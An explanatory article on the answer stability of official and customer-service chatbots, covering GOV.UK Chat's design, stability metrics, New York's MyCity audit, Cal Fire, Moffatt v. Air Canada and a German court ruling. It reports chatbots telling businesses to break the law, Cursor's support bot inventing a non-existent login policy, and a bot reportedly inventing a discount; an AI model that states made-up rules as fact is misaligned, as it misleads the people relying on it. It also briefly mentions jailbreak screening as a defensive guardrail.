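# Do Government and Customer-Service Chatbots Give the Same Answer Twice? Testing Stability on Rules and Policies

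## What these chatbots are and what a stable answer means

Governments and companies use chatbots to answer questions about rules and policies, such as how long a driver has to contest a fine or whether a warranty covers a cracked screen. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "citizen queries" for questions from members of the public about government policies and services that bear on their own circumstances.

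The number of official chatbots grew in 2026. The United Kingdom opened GOV.UK Chat to users of its government app without publicity on 26 March and launched it formally on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Singapore was testing a chatbot in August, and officials stressed that it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). In late September the US government put a chatbot on America.gov, which the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026).

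Answer stability is how consistently a chatbot gives the same operative answer to the same question when the facts and the rule have not changed. The operative answer is the part of a reply that a person would act on, such as yes, no, a sum, a deadline, or "it depends on X". Two replies can give the same operative answer in very different words, or match almost word for word but give a different sum or deadline.

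### One question, step by step

The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, has published a transparency record for it, a public description of how an algorithmic tool works. The record, *GOV.UK Chat*, is dated 7 October 2025 and covers the version then being tested, which at most 2,000 people could use for four weeks. Some details will have changed since. One sample question in the record is "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is the reference number that the UK tax authority gives to people who file their own returns.

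Ordinary pattern-matching code first checks that question for anything shaped like a phone number, email address or payment card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then checks for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into ignoring its instructions, and outputs a pass or a fail, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a developers' page from April 2026.

In the next step, routing, a language model sorts the text by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a real question about government guidance) and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot can now also ask a clarifying question. GDS added this option because some people in the web pilot got no answer when they phrased questions in ways the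 system could not answer confidently.

The UTR question then goes to retrieval, which finds passages of official text and sends them to the model with the question. Amazon's Titan, an embedding model, converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then searches an index of passages converted in the same way for those with the closest numbers. The index covers about 100,000 pages, which remain from more than 700,000 after GDS filters out pages likely to contain personal data and others unsuited to a chatbot. Splitting these pages by heading produces roughly 700,000 passages. According to the developers' documentation, *govuk-chat*, a passage is usually one heading and its text. After the search, a re-ranking layer moves more current and relevant types of document up the list. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends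 the new text to the index, so the index used for answers may change between morning and afternoon.

The model then writes an answer using the question, the retrieved passages, and standing instructions from the Government Digital Service (GDS) to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. Each passage comes with a description of its page and the headings above it. If the guidance doesn't fully answer the question, the system offers a partial answer. GDS lists the model as eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0. The eight digits in the middle are a date, which makes this a pinned version, meaning that the operator names an exact, dated release rather than a label the vendor can point at a newer model. This identifier applies only to October 2025. By March 2026, GDS was referring to a "latest version" and to a system built to take new models as they appear.

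Before the user sees the draft, another call to a language model compares it with a numbered list of rules on topics such as personal data and political rhetoric, and outputs either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules the draft broke. A draft that fails never reaches the user. When the developers adopted this check, they noted in *Output guardrails* (2024) that false positives would block good answers and need monitoring. An answer that passes is sent with links to its source pages, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) urges people to follow. In August 2026, GDS still described the tool as experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

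Language models do at least four jobs here: they check for jailbreaks, route the question, write the reply and check the output. A difference between two replies can start at any of these steps, and one person may get a refusal or a question in return where another got an answer. A tester who looks only at the final wording will miss this.

GOV.UK Chat also uses earlier messages as context for each new question. Its user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends clearing old chats before changing the subject because this makes the answers more accurate. A run therefore means asking one question once in a fresh conversation. Repeating the question in the same conversation would give the chatbot different context each time.

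### Scripted chatbots, generative chatbots and general assistants

GOV.UK Chat is a generative chatbot, which means a language model writes its replies. GDS uses retrieval and instructions to tie the replies to official text. Older, scripted chatbots select from replies that staff wrote in advance. A scripted chatbot should give the same reply to an identical question until somebody edits the script. Unexpected wording can still cause errors, because the software has to match each question to a script and may pick the wrong one or find none.

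People dislike having to find the right phrase, whatever technology the chatbot uses. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), residents interviewed about a city's chatbot for 311, the North American line for non-emergency services, complained that it pushed them into restricted and unnatural phrasing. One asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?"

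Many people ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude instead of using the official tool. These assistants aren't limited to one body's guidance, and the department responsible for the rule controls neither their instructions nor their choice of sources. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* tests language models in this role with 22,066 questions and answers built from GOV.UK text. An operator testing its own chatbot for stability can read the logs and hold parts of the system fixed, while anyone testing a general assistant from outside must rely mostly on its replies.

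### Four kinds of difference

"The chatbot changed its answer" can describe several different events. Suppose a city gives drivers 30 days to contest a parking fine.

| Difference | What the tester varies | What the tester might see |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Nothing | Ten runs of one question: nine replies give 30 days, one gives 14 |
| Between wordings | The phrasing, with every fact kept | "How long do I have to contest a parking fine?" brings 30 days; "dont agree with this parking fine, whats the deadline to fight it" brings 14 |
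| Over time | The date of the test | In March all ten runs give 30 days; in June six of the ten give 14 |
| Between channels | The place where the person asks | The chatbot gives 14 days, the city's web page 30 |

Run-to-run variation means that an unchanged system gives different answers to an identical question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measures stability by asking one question many times and taking the share of replies that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 replies favour one party to a lawsuit and 6 favour the other, stability is 70%. The ten runs in the first row of the table have a stability of 90%. The paper also distinguishes stability from confidence, which is how certain a model is that one particular answer is right. A chatbot can state a deadline without hedging in one run and give a different deadline in the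 next.

Rewording a question should not change the answer if the facts stay the same. A warranty, for example, covers the same damage however the customer asks about it. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) takes roughly this position. But if the rewording leaves out a fact, such as the date of a fine, it becomes a different question, and a different answer may be right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly classifies repeated runs under "consistency" and paraphrases under "robustness".

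The effect of wording is hard to separate from variation between runs, because any two wordings are also two runs. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took real US complaints about financial firms and had language models rewrite each in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status. The models were told to preserve every fact. Three automated systems then chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Average differences between groups of writers were all within half a percentage point, so an audit of group averages alone would have found almost nothing. Some of the disagreement was random variation unrelated to style. Some rewrites also altered facts. Two outside models compared the rewrites with the originals and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but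 the disagreement persisted among rewrites that neither had flagged. These systems decided complaints rather than explaining rules, but anyone testing a chatbot also needs to run each wording repeatedly to tell how much of a difference the wording caused.

Drift is a lasting change in the spread of answers over time, whatever its cause. It is a fault only if the rule has not changed. Suppose the city shortens its deadline from 30 days to 21 for fines issued from 1 July. A chatbot should change its answer on that date, and one that still answers 30 in August for a July fine is stable but wrong. The deadline for a fine issued in June is still 30 days, so a good test question has to include the date of issue.

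A government chatbot and website can disagree even when the language model makes no error. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) records that GOV.UK's site search and GOV.UK Chat used separate indexes, and that developers chose to keep them separate. The chatbot's index also leaves out external government sites such as ons.gov.uk and departmental services such as universal-credit.service.gov.uk, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for *GOV.UK Chat*. A claimant may well read something on one of those sites that the chatbot cannot find. The web page is not always right either, since official pages can also be out of date.

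### Two chatbots that both score 90%

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct under the rule, but chatbots with the same accuracy can behave very differently. For example, two chatbots could each score 90%, the latest figure the Government Digital Service has given for GOV.UK Chat, on a test of 100 questions. One could have a fixed fault and fail only the same ten questions every time, while the other has a random fault and fails any given question one time in ten.

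When a tester asks each question once, the two chatbots score about the same. The fixed-fault chatbot gets exactly 90 right, and the random-fault chatbot gets about 90, usually between 87 and 93. The difference appears when the tester asks every question again. The fixed-fault chatbot misses the same ten questions. The random-fault chatbot is expected to get 81 questions right both times, one wrong both times, and 18 right once and wrong once.

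Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task they take *p*, the share of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The fixed-fault chatbot has a *p* of either 0 or 1 on every question, so it scores 1. The random-fault chatbot has a *p* of 0.9 on every question, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. Its score is 0.04 whether the policy supports approval or denial.

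The score overstates a chatbot's consistency when there are few runs per question. With *K* runs per question, the random-fault chatbot scores 0.64 + 0.36/*K* on average. Five runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, give about 0.71. One run gives exactly 1 for any chatbot, because the success rate in a single run can only be 0% or 100%. A test with one run per question therefore cannot measure run-to-run variation.

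This measure records only success and failure, so it can miss differences between answers about rules. If the deadline is 30 days and a chatbot gives 14 on one run and 60 on the next, it has failed consistently and scores 1, even though two drivers were given different deadlines. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's method would detect the difference because it compares the answers themselves.

The two faults also affect different people. Suppose ten people ask each of the 100 questions. Either chatbot will mislead about a hundred of the thousand askers. With the fixed fault, these are all the people who asked one of ten particular questions. If those ten questions all concern carers' benefits, for example, only people asking about those benefits are misled, and asking again does not help them. The random fault misleads about one asker in ten on every topic. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an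 operator's staff can find a fixed set of failures and repair or isolate them, but cannot do this when the failures change from run to run.

### Does stability matter in itself?

The oldest argument for stability is that like cases deserve like treatment. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, traces the maxim to Aristotle and considers it nearly empty until somebody says what makes two cases alike. That is unusually easy to say here, because two cases are alike when they involve the same question, the same facts and the same rule. If two neighbours in that position get different deadlines, nobody could give them a reason for the difference.

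Public law values consistency, up to a point. Public authorities must handle citizens' affairs impartially and may not take decisions that lack a sufficient basis, a principle that *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) calls the prohibition of arbitrariness. But Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, argues that courts reviewing official action should treat consistency as a background value within the test of reasonableness, not as a separate ground for striking down a decision. It is also doubtful how far these principles apply to chatbots, since GDS states in its transparency record that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists decisions. Still, someone who lets an appeal lapse because of a chatbot's wrong answer loses as much as someone misinformed by an official.

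Stability also matters because people plan around the answers they get. A person who asks a question on Monday and signs a lease on Friday is relying on an answer that shouldn't depend on the day they asked. Advice workers rely on stability even more. If a chatbot always gets the same questions wrong, someone who helps fifty tenants a month can learn which ones and warn people not to use it for those, but they can't do that if the errors are random.

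Random faults also make a chatbot's answers harder to contest. Waldron (2016), in *The Rule of Law*, says that some principles of the rule of law concern procedure and the institutions it needs, such as courts. A complaint about a chatbot is a less formal procedure, but it too needs an agreed record of what the person was told. If a staff member checks a complaint about the random-fault chatbot by asking the question again, they will get the correct answer nine times in ten, and the complainant will look mistaken. Logs help provide that record. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, though users who clear their chats lose their own copy.

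One objection is that only accuracy counts. On this view, giving everyone the same wrong answer does not make it better, and a city that has misinformed one driver about a deadline has no duty to misinform the next. *Foolish Consistency*, an essay on precedent, opens with Hobbes making this point about judges, arguing that no one's error obliges him to persist in it. Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that good enough models will be stable anyway because a chatbot that is always right always gives the same answer. They accept this for perfectly accurate models but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

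The accuracy-only view seems right that an error is no better for being stable. One can even argue that a random error is fairer, because it spreads the harm, while a stable error harms the same people every time. But anyone who cares only about accuracy should still want each question asked more than once, because a single run cannot show how often the chatbot gets it wrong. Repeated runs are also useful before anyone has established the correct answer. If a chatbot gives 30 days on one run and 14 on the next, with the same facts and the same rule, at least one of the replies is wrong.

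## Government cases: New York's business chatbot and others

New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-documented case of an official chatbot giving contradictory answers about rules. Mayor Eric Adams announced it in October 2023 as a pilot for people who ran a business or wanted to open one. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. It drew on more than 2,000 city web pages, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*.

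### The first tests

About five months later The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, asked the chatbot the kinds of questions a landlord or shop owner might ask. It published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. When asked "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" (federal rent subsidies for low-income tenants), the chatbot said no. But New York landlords may not turn tenants away because of their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and that a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

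Consistent faults could explain all these errors, but the reporters also noticed that the chatbot's answers varied. At one point it correctly told one of them that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten staff members asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to.

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), defended the tool, saying the pilot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" and would improve. On 2 April Adams said he had handed the whole article to his staff and told them to fix the problems, but he kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes a new notice on the chatbot's page against treating its replies as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes,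 contradicting the notice.

Microsoft said that week that it was working with city employees to improve the service (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press). From then on, the chatbot may have been changing while people tested it.

### Yes, no and "don't know"

The business news site Quartz and the New York property site Brick Underground soon asked the chatbot about the same housing rule. Brick Underground published its results in *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* (2024).

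| When | Who asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29 March 2024 | One reporter at The Markup | Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | Yes |
| Before 29 March | Ten staff at The Markup | The same | No, all ten times |
| Before 29 March | The Markup | Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No |
| On or after 29 March | Quartz | The same, by its own account | Yes |
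| 11 April | Brick Underground | Must landlords accept Section 8 vouchers or rental assistance? | It did not know |

The Markup's eleven answers on vouchers come closest to a proper repeat test. By Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's measure, stability was ten in eleven, or 91%, and the most common answer, no, was wrong. Eleven answers are too few to estimate stability precisely. A chatbot that answers yes a quarter of the time would still give ten noes in a row in about 6% of attempts, and one that answers yes once in a hundred times would do so in about 90%. The article also doesn't date the two tests, but its wording suggests that the single yes came first. If so, a repair by the city cannot explain the difference, but an update that made the chatbot worse, chance, or something earlier in the conversation that produced the yes could.

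The reply to Quartz is harder to interpret. It came after The Markup's article, so somebody may already have corrected that answer. But when Quartz asked whether a boss could take a cut of workers' tips, it got much the same wrong answer as The Markup, so the city had not yet fixed everything on the list. Quartz could also have got the right answer by chance if the chatbot was still giving it about one time in eleven, and a reporter has more reason to print a contradictory answer than a repeated one. The wording may also have differed. The Markup printed its question as "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?", while Quartz describes a question about what landlords have to do.

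Another question came from a tenant lawyer, named in the follow-up article only as Tyrrell, who asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs. He posted a screenshot of the chatbot's "no". The Markup then asked the chatbot his question twice, word for word, and got two replies drastically different from his. One included the phrases "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen in any earlier answer. They suggested that the chatbot might be undergoing changes. The new phrases are stronger evidence of a change than the different answers are, because an unchanged system can easily switch between yes and no but is less likely to start using a stock disclaimer. However, the comparison is based on only three replies, which two askers received at different times.

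The best evidence of a change is from 11 April, when Brick Underground asked the chatbot 13 renters' questions, each in a new window. Every time, it replied that it lacked the information to answer. In March it had answered housing questions freely. It had told Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, that it was legal to lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on rent. Even if the chatbot had already been refusing half of all renters' questions at random, 13 refusals in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries. Brick's questions may have been harder. But a deputy mayor, Fabien Levy, had by then said that the tool was meant only for business questions, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) later reported that officials had improved some answers and appeared to limit what the chatbot would respond to.

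If the city did narrow the chatbot's scope without telling users, it made a silent update that was incomplete. On 3 April the chatbot still told the Associated Press that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. On 11 April it still answered some general questions about landlords' duties, and gave the wrong minimum night-time temperature for heated flats.

Chance and an unannounced fix probably both contributed to the differing answers that spring. Chance is the simpler explanation for the single yes The Markup received, and a fix for the refusals in April. Either could explain the replies to Quartz and to Tyrrell's question. Telling them apart would have required asking the same questions many more times and recording the time and full transcript of each attempt. The city's logs might have helped, but according to the chatbot's page, the city would review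 questions to improve answers and otherwise delete data within 30 days.

### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, looked at the chatbot again in 2025 as part of an audit of the whole MyCity programme. The Office of Technology and Innovation had expanded the chatbot's coverage that March by adding material from the city's 311 line. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, concludes that the chatbot still gave inconsistent responses to identical questions.

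In their main example, the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from the property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information on this and that its knowledge covered only New York City government topics. Asked again, it gave a detailed answer. This is clearer evidence than anything from 2024 because the same team used the same words both times. However, the auditors do not say how far apart the two attempts were, and they note that OTI was still updating the chatbot's data, which could have changed the answer.

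Refusals like this were common. OTI's own staff had analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23 of them. Asking all 48 again would have shown whether the refusals were random or tied to particular questions. About 24 questions would have switched between a refusal and an answer if each had the same 23-in-48 chance of a refusal on every run, and none would have switched if the chatbot always refused the same questions.

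The auditors also reported that small changes in wording affected the chatbot's answers. The query "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, but moving "kid" to the end of the sentence got a detailed one. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also got a different result. The auditors inferred that the chatbot might serve people with learning disabilities, or people who speak English as a second language, less well than others. That may be true, but these examples can't establish it, because the chatbot had refused the trash question and then answered it when the wording was the same.

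OTI said the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The Comptroller replied that OTI had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, and that dividing by the number of questions users had asked gave between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. OTI had also left out responses that it had marked as having room for improvement. The two offices' figures for negative feedback were even further apart. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs down, while OTI put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The two offices may well have been counting the same complaints, since users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months, and 50 out of 2,200 is 2.3%. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because people who rate an answer are not typical of everyone who gets one.

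None of these numbers measures stability either. OTI's report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, which led the Comptroller to question whether the report was reliable. (The audit is not entirely consistent on this point, since it elsewhere lists "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among the problems in the July and August reports.) A simpler explanation is that weekly reviewers see most users' questions only once, so they could notice a contradiction only if two people happened to ask the same thing in the same period.

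In its formal reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, OTI complained that the auditors relied on isolated examples. The complaint is partly fair, and the auditors state that their test results cannot be projected onto all of the chatbot's answers. But OTI also conceded that generative AI carries a risk of "inconsistent responses to the same exact question", and said that it worked "with the understanding that responses will vary". The auditors had recommended structured testing for inaccurate and inconsistent answers, but OTI disagreed, saying that it already did such testing, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Neither office published the most relevant figures, which are how many questions it repeated and how many of those received different answers.

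### When the city switched it off

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January (Vice, 2026), he named the chatbot as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, confirmed that the city would take it down but had no date yet.

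The city switched the chatbot off between 28 January and 4 February 2026. The Markup reported the removal in an update to its article on 4 February. Wilkins's *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes the notice left in its place, which said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to NYC.gov. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed that Mamdani had got rid of the chatbot.

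Mamdani said he was ending the chatbot because it was expensive and useless. Pekec said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The 2024 tests therefore contributed to its end, though mainly because of the wrong answers they found. Nobody outside the city government can now ask the chatbot the voucher question again.

### California's fire agency

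Cal Fire, which coordinates California's response to wildfires, has had a chatbot on its website since May 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom's office promised "quick, reliable answers" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Reporters at CalMatters, a newsroom that now includes The Markup, tested the chatbot that May and June and published the results in The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). They found that its answers varied with the wording of the question, between runs, over time and between channels.

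When reporters asked what to pack for an evacuation, the chatbot's answer changed with the wording. It gave a specific list in response to "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" When the question used "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" instead, it either linked to the agency's preparedness site or replied that it was not sure about the items. Two of those three terms appear on that site, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

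The chatbot also gave different answers between runs to the question of who issues evacuation orders. Sometimes it correctly said law enforcement, and sometimes it said it did not know. As in New York, this variation weakens the evidence that wording affected the answers, since the article doesn't say how often the reporters tried each version of the packing question. Still, one success and three failures fit a real effect of wording. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies public agencies' chatbots at the University at Albany, told the reporters that nobody with a fire approaching will stop to think about the best way to phrase a question.

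In early May, Cal Fire's chatbot had no answer to "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it listed the subjects it covered, such as current fires and the agency's job classifications. Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, said staff were reviewing users' questions and correcting the answers. These corrections are a more likely cause of the improvement than chance, but they also mean that the reporters, like those in New York, were testing a system while its operator was repairing it.

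The chatbot also said there were no job openings at the agency when the state's jobs site listed two. When the reporters asked about the Ranch Fire, it said the fire was 50% contained as of 10 June. That update was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained. The reply included the date, so a careful reader could at least have seen that the figure was out of date.

Before the launch, Sanchez and a team of about four people tested the chatbot by typing in questions they expected from the public. The article doesn't say whether they asked any question more than once.

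### Two launches in 2026

Alaska's courts prepared more thoroughly. Their assistant, AVA, helps people with probate, the legal process for passing on a dead person's property. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, the team wrote 91 test questions, put each one to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid, the company that built AVA, then refined the answers, and the team repeated the process. Reviewing 91 replies by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), or 15, according to the podcast.

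AVA opened to the public in January 2026, and neither account mentions it giving different answers to the same question. But the testing, as described, would have revealed little of this. LawDroid changed the system between several rounds of testing, so if an answer differed from one round to the next, the team could not have known whether the changes or chance had caused it. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, told NBC News that he expects to check the system regularly after launch, because the companies that supply the underlying models keep releasing new ones and retiring old ones.

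The US government's chatbot on America.gov changed much faster after its launch on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that on the first day it contradicted President Trump and then began to avoid politics. On 30 September, Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers about the 2020 election and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, while others got refusals. By 1 October the chatbot had stopped addressing certain political questions but was still debunking other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), which also noted speculation that the administration had interfered.

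These questions were about political facts, and nobody needed the answers to claim a benefit or contest a fine. The timing of the responses is still useful to anyone planning a test. The chatbot answered at first and refused later, which looks like a deliberate change. On 30 September it did both. The change may have reached some users before others, or the chatbot may have been refusing at random. Without the time of each response, a list of the responses users received cannot show which happened.

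## Customer-service cases and who pays for a wrong answer

Companies' chatbots also misstate rules, and some of those mistakes have led to court cases. The best-known began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare if they applied within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site with the opposite rule, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked a flight out that day and a flight back five days later, both at full price, and applied for the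 reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused to pay it.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided the dispute on written documents alone in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149). Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but never produced them. Finally, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

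Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- **A duty of care.** Rivers found one in the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.
- **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot, and an employee had admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot used "misleading words".
- **Negligence.** Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy, or why customers should check one part of its site against another.
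- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
- **A resulting loss.** Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the fares beforehand and pursued the refund diligently afterwards.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest of $36.14 and fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low. The tribunal's totals were $1,630.36 paid and $979.48 at the bereavement fare, but the fares, charges and taxes itemised in its decision add up to $1,640.36 and $969.48, a difference of $670.88.

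The chatbot gave one rule in this case and the web page gave another. This doesn't show that the chatbot's own answers varied from run to run, because the decision describes only one reply and does not give the exact wording of the question. The decision also doesn't establish whether the chatbot was scripted or generative, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. A script is more likely given the date, since OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after Moffatt's chat. If it was a script, the chatbot probably gave the same wrong answer to everyone who asked that question. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

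Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and the case might have gone differently without it. Moffatt emailed it to the airline on 5 February 2023. Three days later, an employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. After an update, asking the same question again could not have established the content of its November 2022 reply.

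### Cursor's login policy and other company cases

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, were being logged out when they switched devices. Customer support replied, in an email signed "Sam", that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, no such policy existed and "Sam" was an AI bot. eWeek quotes the bot's claim that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

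Air Canada had a written rule to check its chatbot's answer against, but Cursor's bot invented a rule on a subject where the company had none. A test that only compared the bot's replies with published policy pages might therefore have missed the error. The reports don't show whether Cursor's bot gave the same explanation to everyone who asked. An executive quoted by Goldman grouped Air Canada's chatbot with other "hallucinating" chatbots, meaning ones that make things up, but nothing in the tribunal's decision shows that it used a language model.

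Another customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned, probably AI-generated reply several times. The replies were stable but didn't solve her problem.

A dispute in China was closer to Moffatt's. An AI customer-service agent told a used-car buyer, surnamed Gong, that the price included transfer and registration fees, and he paid a deposit. At the handover, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan (about $148) for the transfer, and Gong demanded his deposit back. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes the case, citing a China Consumers Association report on the first half of 2026, but does not report whether he got his money. The association holds that an AI system's output is part of the service a business provides.

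Sometimes the business doesn't want to be held to its chatbot's answer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a UK firm whose chatbot reportedly made up an 80% discount in February 2026, after which the customer ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The only source is an anonymous Reddit post, which is weak evidence that this happened, but the story still raises the legal question of when a chatbot's offer binds the company.

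### Later rulings and regulators' guidance

The most detailed later ruling on a company's own chatbot came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, on 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. It concerned Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 its website chatbot gave three replies about their qualifications:

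| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Yes |
| Which specialist title do the two have? | Specialists in aesthetic medicine |
| Are Rick and Nick specialists? | Yes, in aesthetic treatments |

Neither man had completed specialist training, and the second and third titles do not exist in Germany. The replies all describe the two men as specialists, which is what matters most to a patient, but they give different titles. The difference could have come from the wording of the questions, from chance, or from the earlier replies if all three questions were part of one conversation.

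Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish whether a given answer came from the phrasing of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination. The court held that this did not matter, because the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could influence its answers. The company had shown this after the association's warning letter, when it added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

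The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the case had depended on a duty to take precautions. Patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the fix was easy, so the company should have made it before launch. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, points out that operators can hardly foresee every reply and may learn of a violation only from the faulty output. That concern is fair for unusual questions but much weaker for the questions customers are most likely to ask, because an operator can test those many times before launch.

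The court did not decide whether a company would also be liable for an answer that a user got by asking a leading question. Anyone who might use test results in a dispute therefore has a reason to word the test questions neutrally.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. No patient had to prove that they had relied on the chatbot. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

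Another German court ruled against Google in June 2026 over the AI summaries in its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

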